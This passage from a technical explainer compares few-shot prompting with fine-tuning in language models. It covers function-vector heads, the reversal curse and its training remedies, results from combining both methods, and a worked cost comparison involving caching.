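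Earlier research had credited induction heads with in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt think their results differ mainly because that research measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training and change later.

The relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads depends on how the model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reuse layers, either by copying them during training or by running the same block several times. Disabling induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these models than in an ordinary model, though function-vector heads were still important.

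A single added vector may also be too simple. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) describes a method that both rescales each head's output and adds to it, so the effect can vary with the question.

### How several examples combine

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined prompts with three, five and ten examples, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They found that the function vector of the whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for the individual examples:

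```
v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ
```

Later examples get more weight, and so do examples that identify the task more clearly. The pair "cut → cut" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "go → went" fits only the first. In one set of past-tense prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. Their share of the attention that the heads gave to the examples was 32% when the researchers prevented the examples from influencing one another, and 61% otherwise. The model therefore compares the examples and gives more weight to the informative ones, much as in the Bayesian account.

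This might also explain why accuracy often levels off after a few examples. Once the vector clearly points to one task, further examples add little to it. The researchers only suggest this, and they studied simple word-mapping tasks, which are very different from the kiwi problem.

Some of the attention heads that respond to a task suppress the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia models four examples of a numerical rule and sorted the task-sensitive heads into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Disabling the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, with the largest gain from 54.6% to 61.4%. In the model with the largest gain, disabling both groups left the average support for the right answer almost unchanged, because their effects were equally large and opposite.

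The models were barely better than guessing at these tasks, so the results may not apply to stronger ones. But they suggest that examples may also fail when the task reaches the later layers but other heads then cancel much of its effect. Permanently removing these heads would be risky, since Wang found that the group of such heads in one model supported the right answers when the task was to give opposites.

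### When a probe does better than a prompt

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied what users' requests require and found a large gap between a probe's results and the model's prompted answers. Such a gap may seem to show that a model has an ability it isn't using. The study labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something. Setting an alarm for 17:15, for example, changes something but needs neither outside information nor processing.

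They trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using activations from before the model had begun to answer. They also asked the same models for the labels directly, with a prompt that explained the system and gave four examples. The table shows how often all three labels were right on 920 new requests:

| Model | Probe | Prompt with four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% |
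| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% |

Much of this gap may come from the training data. Choo and colleagues trained three other classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests, without these models' activations, and the classifiers scored between 83% and 86%. For Llama, the best of them accounts for 18 of the 26 points between the probe and the prompt. The three labels can also combine in eight ways, so four examples could cover at most half of the combinations.

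The probes picked up more than wording. On requests with misleading cues, such as a question about a report called "Current Stock" that already gives the number, they got all three labels right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. But the probes' scores had fallen by more than 30 points, so they too had relied partly on surface cues.

Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool, and that a different prompt might close the gap. Adding more examples to the prompt would make the comparison fairer but would also give the model more chance to learn the labels from them. Even if accuracy then matched the probe's, showing that the model used the information the probe found would require an intervention.

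## Examples in the prompt compared with training

The main alternative to putting examples in the prompt is fine-tuning, which affects the model's answers to every later input. Training also has systematic failures. The best known is the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact but can recall it in only one direction.

### The reversal curse

A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?" Berglund and colleagues reported this in 2023, in a paper on models that learn "A is B" but not "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this phrase is a little loose, because swapping the two sides can make a true sentence false, as with "every beagle is a dog". A fair test asks about the inverse relation, such as "child of" after training on "mother of".

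The curse affects facts stored in the weights. When the fact is in the prompt, models can usually reverse it.

### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts with putting the same texts in its prompt. (For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the texts in the prompt, because the model did worse with very long prompts.) The prompt contained the facts themselves, not solved examples of reversal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few such examples would fix the reversal curse.

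They used these four datasets, among others:

| Dataset | Texts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 3,600 short texts about fictional people | Pick the name that fits a description, from four |
| Comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each used ten times | Decide whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Pick the valid conclusion, from six |
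| Categories | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories with invented names | Reversals, syllogisms, and inferences about categories with only one known fact |

The model answered nearly all the questions about celebrities correctly when the texts were in the prompt, and nearly all of them incorrectly after fine-tuning. Guessing would get a quarter right, so the fine-tuned model was following a wrong rule. The training texts gave some celebrities only in the order "name, description" and others in both orders. The model had therefore been trained to produce only some of the names after a description, and it always chose one of those, whatever the description was. If all four options had been names that only came before their descriptions in training, the score might have been closer to chance.

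The pairs that appeared in both orders also gave the model many chances to learn that names and descriptions can swap places, but it did not apply this to the other celebrities.

Putting the texts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on the comparisons, perhaps because of the nonsense words. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the texts in the prompt fell considerably. On the categories, fine-tuning alone did better than chance even on reversals. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, from which it could infer that eagles are birds. For categories with only one known fact, putting the texts in the prompt hardly helped. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of the model with 8 billion weights did better after fine-tuning than with the texts in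 its prompt.

In another experiment, which did use solved examples, the model had to transform formulas by invented rules, such as turning "sin" into "meep" and bˣ into xᵇ. It was then tested on new combinations of the rules. Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but it hardly improved with more, whereas fine-tuning improved.

### Storing the conclusions

Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompt to improve the training data. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to work out what each document implied in combination with the others. The instructions for the first step included a few solved examples, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". Fine-tuning on the original texts plus these inferences did about as well as putting the texts in the prompt on the celebrity tests, and better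 on the comparisons and many of the category tests.

The model could have learned how to reverse facts or just stored the reversed facts. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate sets of invented categories, with added inferences for only one set. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning, so the added inferences had corrected only the facts they covered.

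Their own remedy was to train the model to reason about what it had stored, rewarding correct answers. The benefit carried over to the second set. On syllogisms, this training worked about as well as putting the texts in the prompt, at least for the set used in the reasoning training. It still did much worse than the prompt on strict reversals, where no other chain of facts leads to the answer.

In one successful case, the question asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model recalled one invented person after another (an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist) and checked each description against the question. This avoided the problem because every step used a fact in the direction the model had learned it, from name to description. The method works only if the model recalls the right name and checks it correctly, and it often failed on a single attempt. Without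 this reasoning, the fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts.

### Other training remedies for the curse

Another remedy changes what the model has to predict. In ordinary training on "A > B", the model never has to produce A after seeing B. One alternative puts a copy of the sentence with A blanked out before the full sentence in the training text, so the model practices producing A after seeing B.

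Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B, and tested an older method, which predicts blanked-out words from both sides, on the much smaller BERT-Large. For the simple symbols in the first row, they trained new models from scratch. The last column shows what happened when they never blanked out A:

| Dataset | Words predicted from both sides | Blanked copy, then full sentence | A never blanked out |
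|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

So the methods worked only when they trained the model to produce A. The activations for a fact and its reverse also remained far apart, as if the model had stored two separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked only for linear connections, so a more complicated one might exist.

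Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to real generalisation in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They trained a model with a billion weights on facts such as "the name of Alice's husband is Bob" and added sentences that carry almost no information, such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The model then correctly answered about half of the questions that reversed these facts, such as who Bob's wife is, although no training sentence stated the answers.

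The model also learned a shortcut from the added sentences. It copied the name in the question and answered that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy also depended heavily on the names. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer an explanation that fits this. When they replaced each entity's name with a single unique symbol, ordinary transformers learned to reverse new facts well. They suggest that a model represents a person differently as the subject of a sentence and as the answer to a question, and that similar names interfere with each other during training. The curse would then come from how models handle names rather than from an inability to learn reversal.

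### How the amount of data changes the comparison

With little data, prompting often does better than fine-tuning. In an experiment in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 mathematics problems. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. The three examples probably worked mainly by showing the model how to answer, since three problems can't contain much mathematics. The test problems came from the same dataset as the training problems, so the result doesn't show which method works better on unfamiliar inputs.

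*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) points out that the two learning curves can cross, so which method is better may depend on the amount of data.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with examples in the prompt, using invented languages made of strings of symbols. They measured how well 18 open models could tell new grammatical strings from strings with one error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, some models scored above 0.75 and others below 0.6. When the researchers changed the grammar for the test, both methods did about equally well and coped only with the smallest change.

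These results are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues because the tasks differ. To learn an invented language, a model must pick up a pattern from many strings, which suits training. Reversing a fact requires reasoning about one sentence, which is easier when the sentence is in the prompt.

### Doing both

Developers can also fine-tune a model on prompts that already contain solved examples, and keep examples in the prompt afterwards. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested this with Gemma 2 models on 23 tasks that were difficult for language models in 2022. These are the average accuracies:

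| Weights | Examples available | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 30 | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 billion | About 150 | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| 9 billion | 30 | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| 9 billion | About 150 | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| 27 billion | 30 | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| 27 billion | About 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

Prompting beat fine-tuning with 30 examples but lost to it with 150, because the extra examples barely changed prompting's accuracy. Combining prompting with fine-tuning did best in every row. The prompts had no instructions, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what the task was.

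The study also tested whether the model could say if a series of steps leads back to the starting point when the labels "Yes" and "No" were swapped. Prompting did badly, much as Kossen and colleagues had found with other models. Fine-tuning did much better, and combining it with prompting did especially well. With fewer than ten examples, fine-tuning alone also appeared to be ahead, but only because it was close to guessing, while the models with examples in the prompt solved the puzzle and gave the ordinary answer, which counted as wrong. An instruction explaining the swap substantially improved fine-tuning, both alone and combined with prompting.

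The examples used in this kind of training affect what the model learns. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), a model trained with random examples gains little when it is later given a closely related one. A model trained only with similar examples does worse on questions that resemble none of them. Mixing the two kinds of examples avoided both problems in translation and in writing database queries.

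Training can also move the effect of a prompt into the weights. In context distillation, which *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes, a model learns to behave without a prompt as it would with the prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) used a related method to teach a model new facts. A copy of the model served as the teacher, with an article and a worked answer in its prompt, and the trained model reached 89% accuracy. The result was clearly worse when the teacher's prompt contained only the article or only the answer. Distillation would presumably copy a shortcut into the weights as readily as the intended rule, so developers should first check what the examples have taught the model.

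### Durability and side effects

The effect of fine-tuning lasts only as long as the developer keeps using the fine-tuned model. When a better model comes out, the developer has to repeat the training, but can copy a few examples into the new model's prompt in seconds. The examples may not work as well with the new model, so the developer needs to test them again.

Because fine-tuning is permanent, its side effects are also harder to contain. Bornschein and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on translations from Kurdish and Bemba into English made it slightly worse at that task. They suggest that the model already translated well into English and lost some of this skill in training. Chaudhry and colleagues mixed their model's original training material into their own to keep the model from forgetting how to follow instructions and reason. The training remedy for negation limited such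 damage by penalising changes to ordinary answers.

Examples in a prompt can also do harm, but only in the calls that contain them, and deleting the examples undoes the harm. A developer who adds examples for one task needs to test only that task, whereas a developer who fine-tunes the model has to test everything else it does as well.

### Cost

The table is based on invented prices. It assumes that each example is 200 tokens long, that a company makes 100,000 calls, and that its provider charges $1 per million tokens of input. Many providers offer caching, which stores the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt so that the model doesn't process the same text again. The table assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and ignores the small cost of storing it. It also assumes that a fine-tuning project would cost $2,000, including staff time, and would not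 change the price of each call.

| | 10 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens per call | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Extra tokens in 100,000 calls | 200 million | 10 billion |
| Cost without caching | $200 | $10,000 |
| Cost with caching | $20 | $1,000 |
| Calls before fine-tuning is cheaper, without caching | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Calls before fine-tuning is cheaper, with caching | 10 million | 200,000 |

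At these prices, ten examples cost less than fine-tuning, with or without caching. Using 500 examples would cost the company five times as much as fine-tuning if the examples aren't cached, but half as much if they are.

Most of the $2,000 for fine-tuning would pay for preparing the data and testing the result rather than for computation. Ten passes over 500 examples process 1 million tokens, the same number as ten calls with all 500 examples in the prompt, though each token costs more to process in training.

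Caching works only if every prompt begins with the same text. The examples have to come before the question and stay in the same order, so a system that retrieves different examples for each question gets little benefit. Cached examples take up as much of the context window as uncached ones, and caching does not prevent the loss of accuracy in very long prompts.

Shortening the examples may be cheaper. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* had a model condense a large set of examples into a short text, which worked as well as the full set or better. Combining examples with fine-tuning saves less, because the company pays for the training and still sends examples with every call. But Bornschein and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first example, with little further gain after about five, so these prompts can be short.

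### What each remedy shows about the original failure

If a few examples in the prompt correct a failure, even on inputs unlike those examples, the model probably already had the ability, unless the rule is simple enough to learn from the prompt.

A model may have an ability even if examples in the prompt don't bring it out. Bornschein and colleagues gave Gemma 2 27B strings of 20 zeros and ones and asked it to write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit, which tests whether it can keep count. With 300 solved strings in the prompt, it got barely 2% of the strings entirely right. Fine-tuning on about 100 strings raised this to 100%, and the combined method needed only about 30. There are more than a million such strings, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The small amount of training needed suggests that the model already had most of the ability, though the training may have supplied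 the rest.

Success after fine-tuning on thousands of examples is weaker evidence of what the original model could do, because that much training can create a new ability. Failure after fine-tuning is also ambiguous. In the celebrity experiments, the fine-tuned model had learned the facts in one direction and could reverse them when they were in the prompt, but it could not get from a description to the stored name. Solved reversals about other people would show the model what the question requires, but they probably wouldn't help it retrieve the name.

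A simple test for such failures is to put the missing fact in the prompt and ask again. If the model now answers correctly, the problem was recalling the fact, and looking up the relevant text for the model is likely to help more than giving it solved examples.
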